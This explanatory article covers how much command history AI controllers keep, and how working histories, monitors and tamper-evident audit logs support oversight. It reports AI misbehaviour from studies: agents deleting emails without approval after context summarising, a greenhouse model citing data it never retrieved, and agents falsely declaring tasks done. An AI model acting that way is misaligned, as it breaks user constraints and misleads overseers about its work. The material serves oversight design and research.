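# Keeping a limited history of an AI controller's past commands: uses for oversight and audit, and risks

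## What is a command history, and who reads it?

A command history is a record of the instructions that an automatic system has already issued, usually with some of the information behind each one. Heating systems, industrial plants and language-model agents keep such records. Language-model agents are programs that let a text-generating model act through other software, such as by deleting an email or editing a file. Most systems keep only part of their history because a program can read only a limited amount before each decision, storage costs money, and records of a building or an inbox also reveal information about the people who use it.

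A controller is any system that repeatedly reads its situation and issues the next command. A command is one instruction, such as a heater setting or a call to a software tool. An observation is something the controller reads between commands, such as a temperature, an error message, or a user's reply.

In an invented example, a village hall's controller reads the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the target once a minute, then sets the heater between 0 and 100 per cent of full power and switches the fan on or off. The fan draws in outdoor air, so the hall's managers have a rule that it stays off whenever the heater runs above 50 per cent. A second rule limits the heater to 30 minutes above 80 per cent in any hour. An operator can approve exceptions. At 08:10 one winter morning, the operator allows the heater and fan to run together until 10:00 to clear varnish fumes from a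 new floor.

In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) built a similar real system, a greenhouse measuring 50 by 50 by 60 centimetres with a 100-watt heater, a fan and a live plant. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o chooses the heater level and fan setting and writes a short rationale for each choice.

### Working history, monitor state and audit log

People who speak of a controller's "history" may mean any of three stores, and the differences matter because each store has its own reader.

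The working history is what the controller itself reads when it chooses the next command. Some versions of the greenhouse controller first test candidate settings on a prediction model. Two of these models take the 10 most recent temperatures and control settings as input, or about ten minutes of history at one sample every 60 seconds. A working history can also leave out past commands. *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation* (2026) analyses a controller that reads only a fixed window of recent measurements. The controller is built on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. The paper treats a window of measurements and past commands as an alternative input. It also separates out the part of the best command that depends on measurements older than the window, which the controller cannot take into account.

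A monitor is a separate program or model that checks commands against rules or looks for misbehaviour, and the monitor state is the information it keeps. In the village hall, this need only include a tally of the minutes in the past hour when the heater ran above 80 per cent and a note that the fan exception expires at 10:00. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes the equivalent for language-model agents as a compact representation of everything observed so far, including the user's constraints, permissions, resources already used and actions that failed.

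*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how such a state changes. Before a command runs, the monitor works out the state that would result and checks it against the policy. Suppose the heater has already used its allowed 30 minutes of hard running and the controller requests 90 per cent. The monitor projects a tally of 31, blocks the command, leaves the tally at 30 and sends the controller an explanation so that it can try something else. If the command had passed the check, the monitor would have let it run and saved the new tally.

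The audit log is a record for people to inspect. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical decisions to the people who own and approve them. This trail covers a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to incidents after release, so a log of commands is only one part of it. The controller should not be able to alter the audit log. An auditor can check for later changes if each entry contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous one, which is called a hash chain.

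| Store | Who writes it | Who reads it | What bounds it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working history | The controller, or the software that runs it | The controller, before each command | A number of entries, a stretch of time, a text budget or a summary | Choosing the next command |
| Monitor state | The monitor | The monitor, as each command arrives | The rules, since the monitor needs only what they refer to | Blocking or flagging commands |
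| Audit log | Software outside the controller's reach, and people who record approvals | Operators, auditors, investigators | A retention period | Reconstructing and judging what happened |

A designer can build all three on one file, and in small systems this is often tempting. *Agentao* (2026), which presents a software framework for running agents, argues for keeping passing context, session state, persistent memory and generated files apart, because persistent state can leak, go stale or influence a later, unrelated session. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar separation for its hosted agents. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an append-only log of everything that happened in a session, kept outside the model's context window, which is the text the model can read at one time. The software around the model can fetch any slice of the log, such as the events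 just before a particular action. The log is therefore a durable backing store for the working history, but it is not automatically an audit log, because the software that runs the agent also writes the entries.

### Ways to limit the record

The simplest limit is to keep only the last *k* entries. With *k* set to 10, the hall's controller at 09:40 reads the entries from 09:30 to 09:39. These include the recent temperatures and settings, which may be all it needs to control the heater, but not the operator's approval from 08:10.

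A time window keeps every entry from a set period, such as the past hour. If the controller issues exactly one command a minute, this is the same as keeping the last 60 entries, but the two differ when the rate changes. For example, if the controller hangs from 09:00 to 09:20, then at 09:40 a one-hour window holds 40 entries, while the last 60 entries reach back to 08:20. Only the time window gives the right count for the rule about 30 minutes in any hour.

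When the controller is a language model, a text budget also limits its history, because a context window restricts the total length of entries rather than their number. With a budget of 2,000 words and entries of 20 words each, the controller can read 100 entries. If the fan's electronics then return a 1,000-word fault report, the report pushes out the 50 oldest entries, whatever they contain.

A retention period sets how long records are kept before deletion, and it normally applies to the audit log. If the period is 30 days, the managers can look up any minute of the past month. But if a group that hired the hall in January disputes its heating bill in March, the entries needed to check it will be gone. Record-keeping laws, such as the EU AI Act's logging requirement for high-risk systems, may also affect how long the period should be.

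The last way is to replace raw entries with a summary. At 09:00 the hall's software might record only that, in the first hour, the room warmed from 14 to 17 °C, the heater ran mostly at 75 per cent, the fan ran throughout, and no faults occurred. This is accurate, but it omits that the fan was running under an exception with an end time. At 10:05 the controller therefore reads only that heater and fan have worked well together all morning, and it may well keep running them together.

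Several teams have measured this kind of loss in language-model agents. When an agent's accumulated text grows too long, it continues from a summary, a process usually called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gave an agent an inbox to clean up and told it not to delete emails without the user's approval. After 100,000 tokens (word fragments), the system summarised the session, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. Across 20 random seeds and five wordings of that message, no session contained an unapproved deletion before the summary, but 30 per cent did after it. When the user restated the constraint straight after the summary, the share fell only to 13 per cent.

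The result holds beyond that one inbox. In *Governance Decay* (2026), no model broke a policy while its full text was in context, but after one summarising step the pooled violation rate was 30 per cent, and it reached 59 per cent for two of the models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between users and agents and found that summarising dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. These tests covered email, office policies and software, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to a heater. But the operator's approval in the hall is the sort of entry at risk, because it occurs once and concerns how the controller should work rather than the temperature it is trying to reach.

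Anthropic points out that the usual techniques for shortening a context all involve irreversible choices about what to keep, and that it is hard to know in advance which text a later step will need. A system can recover summarised entries only if it has stored the originals elsewhere.

### What one entry holds

The entry for 09:40 in the hall's audit log could look like this.

| Field | Content at 09:40 |
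|---|---|
| Time | 09:40, with the date |
| Command | Heater 75 per cent, fan on |
| Inputs | Indoors 18.2 °C, outdoors 3.0 °C, target 20.0 °C |
| Rule checks | Fan rule: breach, exception applies. Hard-heating cap: 12 of 30 minutes used |
| Approval | Operator's exception of 08:10, valid until 10:00, reason: varnish fumes |
| Outcome | Both devices confirmed the setting; indoors 18.3 °C at 09:41 |

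Security practice has a shorter standard list. Under *AU-3*, Tarleton State University's version of a requirement from the US standards institute NIST, each audit record must establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identity of the people or things involved. That would be enough for a login, where a reviewer mostly needs to know who tried to enter and whether they got in. But the list omits inputs and rule checks, so it leaves out much of what someone reviewing a controller needs.

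Approvals should have their own entries as well as a mention in the command's entry. Ojewale and colleagues would record each approval or waiver with its owner, reasons, scope, any time limit and references to supporting documents. The 09:40 entry then only has to refer to the one from 08:10. *Agentao* also lists proposed actions, permission decisions and errors as worth recording. If a controller asked for 90 per cent heat forty times and was blocked each time, a log of only the commands that ran would not show it.

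A command is often impossible to judge without its inputs. "Heater 75 per cent, fan on" is sensible at 18.2 °C with fumes to clear, wasteful at 24 °C, and a breach of the rules if nobody approved it. Rasheed and colleagues report a real example of this from their greenhouse. They asked an AI controller to raise the greenhouse from 28.4 °C to 31.0 °C when the air outside was at 22.6 °C, and told it to use a database of earlier runs as a guide. The controller looked up when one of those runs had started and ended, but never retrieved its temperatures and settings. It then set the heater to 75 per cent, turned the fan on, and cited "historical data" in its rationale.

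Both settings are within the permitted range, so the command alone would not alarm a reader. A reader who also has the temperatures can see that the fan was bringing in air almost six degrees cooler than the greenhouse while the heater was running. A reader needs the list of database queries to see that the controller had no data to cite. The rationale alone would have misled a reviewer. Rasheed and colleagues note that the settings resembled the controller's recent ones, and they propose a check that stops any command for which the controller retrieved no evidence. This is a single worked case, so it doesn't show how often the fault occurs.

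### Oversight and control

Record-keeping for AI systems usually comes under the heading of "human oversight", a phrase that covers several activities. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews how management writers, engineers and regulators use the terms "control" and "oversight", and proposes a distinction between them. Control means operational measures that act before or while the system runs to prevent failures. Oversight means either review after the fact or policy and governance work, and it aims to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to avoid the next one. In this sense, people and safeguards exercise control over the hall's controller, which is different from the controller's own control of the heater.

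On this account, a monitor that blocks a command before it runs is a control measure, and so is the operator's decision about which exceptions to allow. The managers who read the log on the first Monday of the month are doing oversight. A monitor that only alerts the operator falls between the two. Manheim and Homewood class this kind of anomaly detection as passive oversight because nobody watches continuously, and they note that someone must still exercise control after the alert to prevent anything. The same tally of minutes can therefore serve control or oversight, depending on what the managers connect it to.

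The distinction also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A company can describe this as two systems, one overseeing the other, or as a single system that includes a person. Manheim and Homewood regard the choice as a management decision with practical consequences, and want companies to document which method of supervision they rely on and how it can fail.

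An audit is the most formal kind of oversight, in which people, preferably not those who run the system, compare a record with stated rules. Manheim and Homewood write that auditing logs for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what happened, and that human reviewers miss errors because they are fallible or do not understand the system well enough. No manager will read all 1,440 commands that the hall's controller issues each day, so the review depends on whether the entries contain enough information for someone to search for a breach and recognise an approved exception.

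In the hall, the controller may need only ten minutes of history, the monitor needs an hour's tally and one expiry time, and an auditor may want months. Keeping more history carries risks in each case. Old entries can mislead a controller, a long log exposes information about the people who use the building, and someone can plant a false entry in any store that a system reads. The question for each store is how much history it needs and at what risk.

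## How many past commands does a controller need to act well?

Suppose the thermometer in a village hall reads 16 °C at 07:00 on two winter mornings. Before the first, a party kept the hall warm until midnight, and the brick walls still hold heat. Before the second, the hall stood empty for a week, and the heater has just warmed the air for an hour at 75 per cent power. The cold walls will keep drawing heat from the room, so the heater needs a higher setting on the second morning. The controller cannot distinguish the two cases from the 16 °C reading alone, but it can if it also has the last hour of temperatures and heater settings, because a room that warms slowly at 75 per cent power must be losing heat somewhere.

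The thermometer is also off by a few tenths of a degree each time, and an average of several readings is more accurate than a single one. A controller therefore needs history when its measurements are incomplete or noisy. If it could measure everything relevant exactly, past temperatures and settings would add nothing.

### Replacing the past with one estimate

Engineers use the word "state" for everything about a system's present condition that affects what it does next. In the hall, that includes the warmth of the walls as well as that of the air. For linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the command plus a random disturbance, there is an exact answer to how much history the best controller uses. In symbols:

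x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + disturbance

y(t) = C·x(t) + noise

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x(t) | The state at step t, as a distance from the target |
| u(t) | The command at step t |
| y(t) | The measurement at step t |
| A | How much of the state carries over to the next step |
| B | How strongly a command moves the state |
| C | How the state shows up in the measurement |
| x̂(t) | The controller's estimate of x(t) |
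| K | How strongly the controller reacts to the estimate |
| L | How strongly a surprising measurement changes the estimate |

The aim is to keep the average of Q·x² + R·u² low, where Q is the price of being off target and R is the price of effort. If the designer has A, B and C, and the disturbance and noise follow normal distributions of known size, the best controller has two parts. The first is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It keeps a single estimate and updates it at each step:

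x̂(t+1) = A·x̂(t) + B·u(t) + L·(y(t) − C·x̂(t))

The first two terms predict the next state from the old estimate and the command. The last term corrects the prediction by L times the difference between the actual and expected measurements. The second part of the controller sets the command in proportion to the estimate, u(t) = −K·x̂(t).

In a simplified example, a controller balances a pole whose state is one number, its lean. Left alone, the lean grows by half at each step, so A = 1.5. The other values are B = C = 1, K = 1.2 and L = 1.1, where K and L are the best gains when Q is 2.2, R is 1, and the variances of the disturbance and noise are 1.1 and 1. If the estimate is 2, the command is −2.4, and the filter predicts a lean of 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 at the next step. The sensor then reads the present lean as 2.3, where the filter expected 2, so the filter adds a correction of 1.1 × 0.3 = 0.33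 to its prediction, giving a new estimate of 0.93. The controller can now delete the reading, the command and the old estimate, because 0.93 contains everything in them that bears on the next command.

In this ideal case, the controller needs no log. A system with twelve state variables needs twelve stored numbers, however long it has been running.

### What a finite window leaves out

A controller that lacks A, B or C cannot run this filter, and their true values drift anyway as parts wear and conditions change. A trained neural network can instead use a window of recent entries to infer both the state and how the system responds. Al-Sunni, Bin Mohaya, Dolan and Seiler derive what such a window misses when it holds only measurements in *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation*.

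Start from the filter and put the best command, −K·x̂(t), in place of u(t). Collecting the terms in x̂(t) gives

x̂(t+1) = F·x̂(t) + L·y(t), where F = A − BK − LC

Each estimate is now F times the previous one plus L times the newest measurement. The previous estimate has the same form, so one can substitute for it in turn. After n substitutions, the best command is

u(t) = −K·[L·y(t−1) + F·L·y(t−2) + … + Fⁿ⁻¹·L·y(t−n)] − K·Fⁿ·x̂(t−n)

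Everything in the square bracket is a measurement inside the window. The last term, the remainder, depends on x̂(t−n), the estimate that summarizes everything older than the window. If F lies between −1 and 1, the remainder shrinks geometrically, because each measurement added to the window multiplies it by F.

F combines the three ways an old estimate affects the next one. If the old estimate is one unit higher, the prediction rises by A. The command pushes back harder, which lowers the prediction by BK. The expected measurement also rises, which lowers the correction by LC. For the pole, F = 1.5 − 1.2 − 1.1 = −0.8.

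If the window also holds past commands, the controller can read them directly instead of reconstructing them from old estimates, so BK drops out. The best command is again a sum over the window plus a remainder, but the remainder now shrinks by a factor of A − LC at each step. For the pole, A − LC = 0.4. After ten steps, the factor on the remainder is 0.8¹⁰ (about 0.107) with measurements alone and 0.4¹⁰ (about 0.0001) with commands too. To bring the factor down to 1 per cent or less, the controller needs 21 measurements without commands, or 6 pairs of measurement and command.

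Storing commands does not always shorten the window. In a water tank, the level stays constant until a pump changes it, so A = 1. With K = 0.5 and L = 0.4, F is 0.1 and A − LC is 0.6. Two measurements without commands bring the factor down to 1 per cent, while the formula that uses commands needs ten measurement-command pairs. The table adds a pole that falls much faster.

| System (B = C = 1) | A | K | L | F | A − LC | Factor after 10 steps, measurements only | Factor after 10 steps, with commands |
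|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pole | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.107 | 0.0001 |
| Water tank | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0000000001 | 0.006 |
| Fast-falling pole | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | −1.9 | 0.3 | 613 | 0.000006 |

In the last row, F lies outside the range from −1 to 1, so the remainder grows as the window gets longer. This makes the sum over measurements useless as an approximation, although the full controller works well. In systems with several state variables, the letters stand for matrices, and the remainder shrinks when F's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below one. Al-Sunni and colleagues note that their assumptions guarantee a spectral radius below one for A − LC but not for F.

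The measurement-only formula also assumes that every past command was optimal. If an operator switched the pump by hand ten minutes ago, the tank's two measurements no longer give the right estimate. A window that includes commands avoids this problem because it uses each command only as a record of the input the system received. It works no matter who chose the command, provided the log shows what the machine actually did.

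With one state variable, a controller can work from a much shorter history, just its last command and one measurement. The last command was −K times the last estimate, so dividing it by −K gives the estimate back, and the controller reduces to u(t) = F·u(t−1) − KL·y(t−1). But this assumes the last command was correct. After an override or a mistake, the formula produces a wrong estimate from that command, and the error feeds into the next command.

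### One window on 28 simulated systems

Al-Sunni and colleagues tested the measurement-only window on 28 simulated mechanical, electrical and robotic systems, each with 2 to 12 state variables. They trained one transformer of about 204,000 parameters to imitate the best controllers for 15 of them, including a pendulum, a DC motor and several robot arms. They did not train it on the other 13, which included a Segway and a fluid tank. At each step the transformer received the 20 most recent measurements, covering 0.4 seconds, along with the cost settings and noise levels. It did not receive the system matrices A, B and C or any past command.

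They ran each system 225 times and compared the network with the best possible controller, which used the full measurement history and faced the same disturbances. The network's median extra control cost was 0.4 per cent on the 15 familiar systems and 1.0 per cent on the 13 new ones after fine-tuning, a short round of further training on each system. The highest medians were 2.7 per cent for the Segway and 2.3 per cent for a vibrating beam. None of the 6,300 runs went out of control.

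The derivation helps explain why a short window can add so little to the control cost. The extra cost is a weighted average of the squared difference between the network's command and the best one, so halving the difference cuts the extra cost to a quarter, and a small difference adds very little.

The fine-tuning used recordings of the best controller for each new system, so someone had to design that controller first. The evaluation tested only one window length, 20 measurements, which was enough for these linear systems. It doesn't show whether fewer would suffice, or how many a controller would need if its history included commands.

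The researchers left out past commands so that the network's own actions would not be fed back into its input. They also argue that, when the best controller is running, past commands follow from past measurements and so add no information. That argument applies to the full history. In a short window, commands can stand in for measurements that have dropped out, as the balancing pole shows. The researchers leave the comparison for future work.

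### Robots that learn from demonstrations

In the linear theory, a longer window does no harm as long as F is small enough. Controllers that learn from examples are less predictable. Many recent tests use vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

Some tasks need a long history. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) gives the example of a robot that lifts an object and discovers that the object's weight is off-centre. This should affect the next grasp, but the current image doesn't show it once the robot has put the object down. In *WorldToken* (2026), a robot had to put blocks in order by swapping them. Lengthening its history from 32 to 608 timesteps raised its success rate from 28 to 95 per cent. All 24 episodes that needed only one swap succeeded at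 every length, so the whole gain came from episodes that needed several. With 64 timesteps, the robot completed the first swap but failed to finish.

How far back a window reaches can matter more than how many entries it holds. *Temporal Forcing* (2026) kept seven past frames but spaced them further apart, so that they reached back 2.8 seconds instead of 1.4. Average success on simulated manipulation tasks rose from 78.6 to 93.6 per cent. *IntentVLA* (2026) used tasks where the same image can call for different movements depending on what came before. Four frames spread over the last 16 gave 28.1 per cent success, compared with 10.4 per cent for the four most recent frames.

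Longer histories stop helping beyond some length. The full *IntentVLA* method had average success rates of 39.9, 45.8 and 43.7 per cent with windows of 8, 16 and 24 frames. Tasks with several possible goals kept improving up to 24 frames, while two other groups got slightly worse. The paper recommends the shortest window that includes the event that determines the right movement. In *HiF-VLA* (2025), success peaked at a history length of 8, at 94.4 per cent with one camera view and 96.4 per cent with several.

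*ActMem-VLA* (2026) tested past commands specifically, using a robot controller that keeps a compressed memory of the movements it has already executed. Removing that memory lowered success by 41.7 percentage points on one long task but raised it from 45.0 to 50.0 per cent on another. The complete system, which includes the memory, had the best average over the three tasks in this comparison.

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues investigated why history can hurt performance. In *BPP* (2026), they tested three versions of a controller on a real two-armed robot, using four tasks that can't be done reliably without memory. The first version saw only the current view, and the second saw a raw history of past views. The third saw the current view plus a few keyframes, which are images of past events that matter to the task, such as the opening of a drawer. The table shows the percentage of successful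 attempts.

| Task | Current view only | Raw history | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search six drawers for a key | 11.1 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Put in two handfuls of marshmallows, then press a button | 40.0 | 25.0 | 65.0 |
| Swap a mug on a coffee machine | 0.0 | 5.0 | 60.0 |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 6.5 | 21.0 | 56.0 |
| Average | 14.4 | 12.8 | 53.6 |

Without history, the robot repeatedly opened and closed the same drawer, or pressed the button after one handful. With raw history, it sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as though replaying a demonstration. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the raw-history failure to limited coverage in the training data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and the demonstrations contain only a few of them, mostly from people who did the task well. A robot that fumbles a grasp soon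 has a history unlike any in its training, and its learned responses no longer suit the situation. Keyframes avoid much of this problem because a fumbled attempt and a clean one leave the same short record.

In the hall, this would mean keeping the operator's approval from 08:10 and dropping most of the temperatures since. But someone has to define which events to keep. In *BPP*, people wrote a description of the keyframes for each task, and a separate vision-language model looked for them, with a delay of 3 to 5 seconds per query. When that model misclassified an empty scoop as full, the robot pressed the button too early.

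More training data may also solve the problem, though the evidence conflicts. On the mug task, Sobol Mark and colleagues found that extra demonstrations at first made the raw-history controller worse, but with enough of them it caught up with the keyframe version. *Workspace Models* (2026) uses test tasks that require a history of at least a certain length. Controllers trained on the full history did worse as that length grew, and their success rate appeared to level off even with more demonstrations.

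Whether a history helps can also change during a task. *MOON* (2026) studied robots that follow written directions through a building. While a robot was on its route, replacing its history with one from another scene lowered success by 6 to 20 points, so the content was useful. Once the robot had strayed, the deficit was 13.2 points with the full history, 13.0 with the entries shuffled, and 12.5 with another scene's history, so it hardly depended on what the entries contained.

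Such experiments can easily overstate the benefit of history, because a controller with a longer window also has more inputs, which may help it even if they contain nothing about the past. To separate the two effects, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) vary a robot's record of its own position from 1 to 96 frames and compare each version with a control that fills the same slots with copies of the current frame (*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*). They count only a gain over that control as a benefit of history. The other robot tests here mostly compare one length with another, so the best lengths they find are specific to a design and a set of tasks.

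### Language-model agents

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have similar trouble without any history. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (Lee and Choi, 2026) reports tests of four small models, which people can host on their own machines, on 361 everyday computer tasks. With no past screenshots, the agents succeeded about 18 per cent of the time, and many got stuck clicking the same menu repeatedly. One past screenshot raised the success rate to over 25 per cent. The rate was 28.56 per cent with four past screenshots and 27.16 per cent with eight.

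With longer histories, the agents got stuck in loops less often but more often declared a task finished when it was not. This may be a worse failure for anyone overseeing the agent, because a false report of success is harder to notice than a loop.

*HumanCLAW* (2026) varied text history and the number of images separately for models that steer a simulated human body. Without any text history, the models reached their destination in 11.0 per cent of 100 episodes and never interacted with the target object. With the standard ten text entries and one image, the rates were 27.0 per cent for reaching the destination and 18.9 per cent for interacting with the object. Longer text histories added little. Increasing the number of images from one to ten lowered the rates to 13.0 and 3.8 per cent.

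Results like these suggest dropping the bulky observations and keeping the commands. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an agent that fixes software bugs. Observations, such as file contents and test output, make up about 84 per cent of the text in an average turn. The researchers kept every command and all the agent's reasoning, but replaced observations more than M turns old with a short placeholder. In a trial on 150 tasks, the agent fixed the largest share of bugs at M = 10 and a smaller share at M = 20. They ran that trial once, so the exact peak is uncertain.

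They then compared the method, with M = 10, against keeping everything, on 500 tasks and five model configurations. Costs fell by half or more in four of the five. The solve rate changed by less than 3 points in four configurations, and chance could explain each of these differences. In the fifth, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, the solve rate dropped from 40.4 to 36.4 per cent. Summarising old turns did worse in that configuration, at 31.4 per cent.

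The software agent therefore keeps its commands and discards old observations, while the transformer controller for linear systems keeps its measurements and discards old commands. Each choice suits its setting. A measurement from a motor is a few numbers, and the controller cannot take it again. An agent's observation may be a thousand-line file that it can reopen, whereas a command takes one line and records what the agent has already tried.

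Discarding old observations can help or hurt an agent, depending on the model and the questions. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that answer hard questions by searching documents. The agents kept all their tool calls and reasoning but only the last five observations. The largest gain in accuracy, 11.7 points, went to a mid-sized model with a strong search engine, which found the right evidence but could not pick it out from everything else on the pages. The largest loss, 4.8 points, went to a more capable model, GPT-OSS-120B, on one set of questions. The same model gained 8.0 points on a different set, where its initial score was lower.

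A record of failed commands helps an agent as well as an auditor. Zhang and colleagues made one exception to the rule and always kept error messages from failed tool calls. When they hid old errors too, the share of failed attempts to open a page rose from 18.6 to 22.6 per cent for one model and from 20.4 to 24.6 per cent for another.

Evidence on whether an agent should also reread its own words is mixed. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), keeping a model's earlier reasoning improved its results on a test of multi-turn tool use by about 2 to 5 per cent. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested each model on 48 tasks, both with its own earlier replies in view and from a fresh text without them. Only the fresh start succeeded in 34 model-task pairs, and only the full history succeeded in 5. Mistral-7B tended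 to keep asking for more information at the last turn when its earlier replies were in view, and to answer when they were not.

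## What goes wrong when a controller reads its own past commands?

Suppose the hall's managers want a controller that imitates their caretaker. One morning he sets the heater by hand every minute from 08:00 to 10:00, keeping it at 75 per cent until the room reaches 20 °C at 09:30 and at 30 per cent after that. Software records the 120 commands with the temperatures, and a learning program searches for a rule that predicts each command from the entries before it.

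The rule "repeat the last command" correctly predicts 118 of the 119 commands after the first, because the caretaker changed the setting only once. A rule that follows the thermometer can score worse. For example, if a reading is a few tenths of a degree too high and the rule turns the heater down at 09:26, it gets four commands wrong. The copying rule would probably also score better on recordings from other mornings, since the caretaker rarely changes the setting then either. But a controller that uses the copying rule starts at 75 per cent and stays there, however hot the hall gets.

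A learned controller may copy only in part. A simple model of this is

u(t) = w·u(t−1) + (1 − w)·v(t)

where u(t) is the command, v(t) is the setting that the present readings call for, and w is the weight on the last command. With w = 0.95, if the readings suddenly call for 30 per cent instead of 75, the heater is still at 57 per cent after ten minutes and at 40 per cent after thirty. In training, u(t−1) came from the caretaker and was nearly always a good guide. In use, it is the controller's own last output, so one wrong command feeds into the next. The linear theory uses past commands differently, as a record of the input the room has received.

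### Causal confusion and copycats

An early paper on this problem, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), describes a network that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to respond to the pedestrian in the road, and drives better.

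De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated control problems and Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the network's input. Networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those that didn't, or never caught up. In Pong, the network that saw it predicted unseen demonstrations more accurately but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving simulation in which a network given a history of the car's own positions matched held-out demonstrations better than one without it. When driving, however, the network with the history covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other, and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38.

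Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, traced the problem more specifically to networks copying the previous command. They expected this wherever a demonstrator's commands change slowly and the network can work out the last command from its history. They trained networks on six simulated movement and reaching tasks, giving each network two successive sets of joint positions, and measured how well a small program could predict each command from the nine before it. On all six tasks, the learned controller's commands were more predictable than the demonstrator's. One simulated walker kept its right knee extended and fell over, and some controllers trained to make a robot run never got it moving.

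The table gives average scores on four of the tasks. The remedy in the fourth column trains a second network to recover the previous command from the controller's internal representation, and penalises the controller for what this network recovers. The penalty excludes information that the next command also contains.

| Task | One set of positions | Two sets | Two sets, with remedy | Demonstrator |
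|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Half-cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

History helped on five of the six tasks, but copying kept the controllers well below what the same information could support. On the hopper, the penalty used as a remedy, on its own, raised the error in predicting the demonstrator's next command about tenfold while the score more than doubled. A designer who chose between controllers by prediction error would have picked the one that copied. Wen and colleagues report that the gains with camera images were not significant.

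Withholding past commands from a controller does not always stop it from copying them. Al-Sunni and colleagues gave their transformer only measurements, partly to prevent copying, but Wen's networks copied past commands they had never received as input. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) describes how networks commonly recover past commands from successive observations. In the hall, two temperatures taken a minute apart show roughly how hard the heater has been running.

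### Training remedies

Some designers hide the history only part of the time. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), a paper on software that plans a car's route, cites a method that drops the car's past positions from half of the training examples, so the network has to use other cues. Wen and colleagues tried a version that drops parts of the observation history. Scores fell for two simulated robots, from 592 to 283 for the walker and from 820 to 406 for the half-cheetah, because the history also held the only information about speed.

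More recent controllers can have the opposite fault: their commands follow too loosely from earlier ones. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared older networks, which output a single best command, with diffusion policies, which generate a movement by removing noise from a random sequence in steps. The older networks' commands followed from earlier commands more closely than the demonstrators' did. The diffusion policies' commands followed far less closely than the demonstrators', even though these policies received long histories.

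Torne and colleagues' remedy is to train the network to reconstruct its past movements as well as predict the next ones. During use, the network generates several candidates, and the robot executes the one whose reconstructed past best matches what it actually did. They report success rates about three times as high on average for long-history controllers, and 80 per cent on some tasks that existing methods always failed.

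Sobol Mark and colleagues tested the same remedy on their two-armed robot, after changing how the image-processing part of the network learns. The average success rate rose from 12.8 to 31.8 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent for keyframes. The remedy worked well when past movements revealed the stage of the task, as in restacking the puzzle. It did not help in the drawer search, where the robot pulls its arm away the same way whether it found the drawer empty or failed to grasp the key.

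Forcing the network to learn the right summary can also backfire. In a simulated password task, Sobol Mark and colleagues trained the controller to report how many buttons it had pressed. It became more accurate on demonstrations but less accurate on its own attempts, and its success rate fell from about 56 to 19 per cent. Predicting longer sequences of future movements reduced the reliance on misleading history, but a large gap remained between performance on demonstrations and in use.

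A history can also change a controller's behaviour without improving it. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) tested a two-armed robot on pairs of histories that required different targets while the current input stayed the same. The robot chose the correct target in 6 of 32 attempts on one task and 8 of 32 on the other. Swapping the history changed the joint angles by 0.0076 radians, while changing the random seed changed them by 0.0674, about nine times as much. A designer who checks only whether the memory affects behaviour would miss this failure.

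### A greenhouse controller with a database of past runs

A language model can use past commands without any training on them. In the greenhouse experiment by Rasheed and colleagues, each prompt gives GPT-4o the target and the indoor and outdoor temperatures. One version has no other help, another can query a database of earlier runs, and the rest can consult a prediction model.

In the worked examples, the database holds a run by a model predictive controller, which simulates the next few steps and picks the sequence of commands that scores best on its objective. GPT-4o therefore uses another controller's past commands to guide its own.

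All versions followed the target temperature. The version with the database and one with a neural prediction model had among the lowest average errors. The plain version's error was only slightly higher when its prompt also asked it to use the fan sparingly. Access to past runs made the behaviour stable, because GPT-4o tended to reuse settings that had worked in similar conditions. With this access, it also kept the heater mostly near zero or full power, while the plain version often chose intermediate levels.

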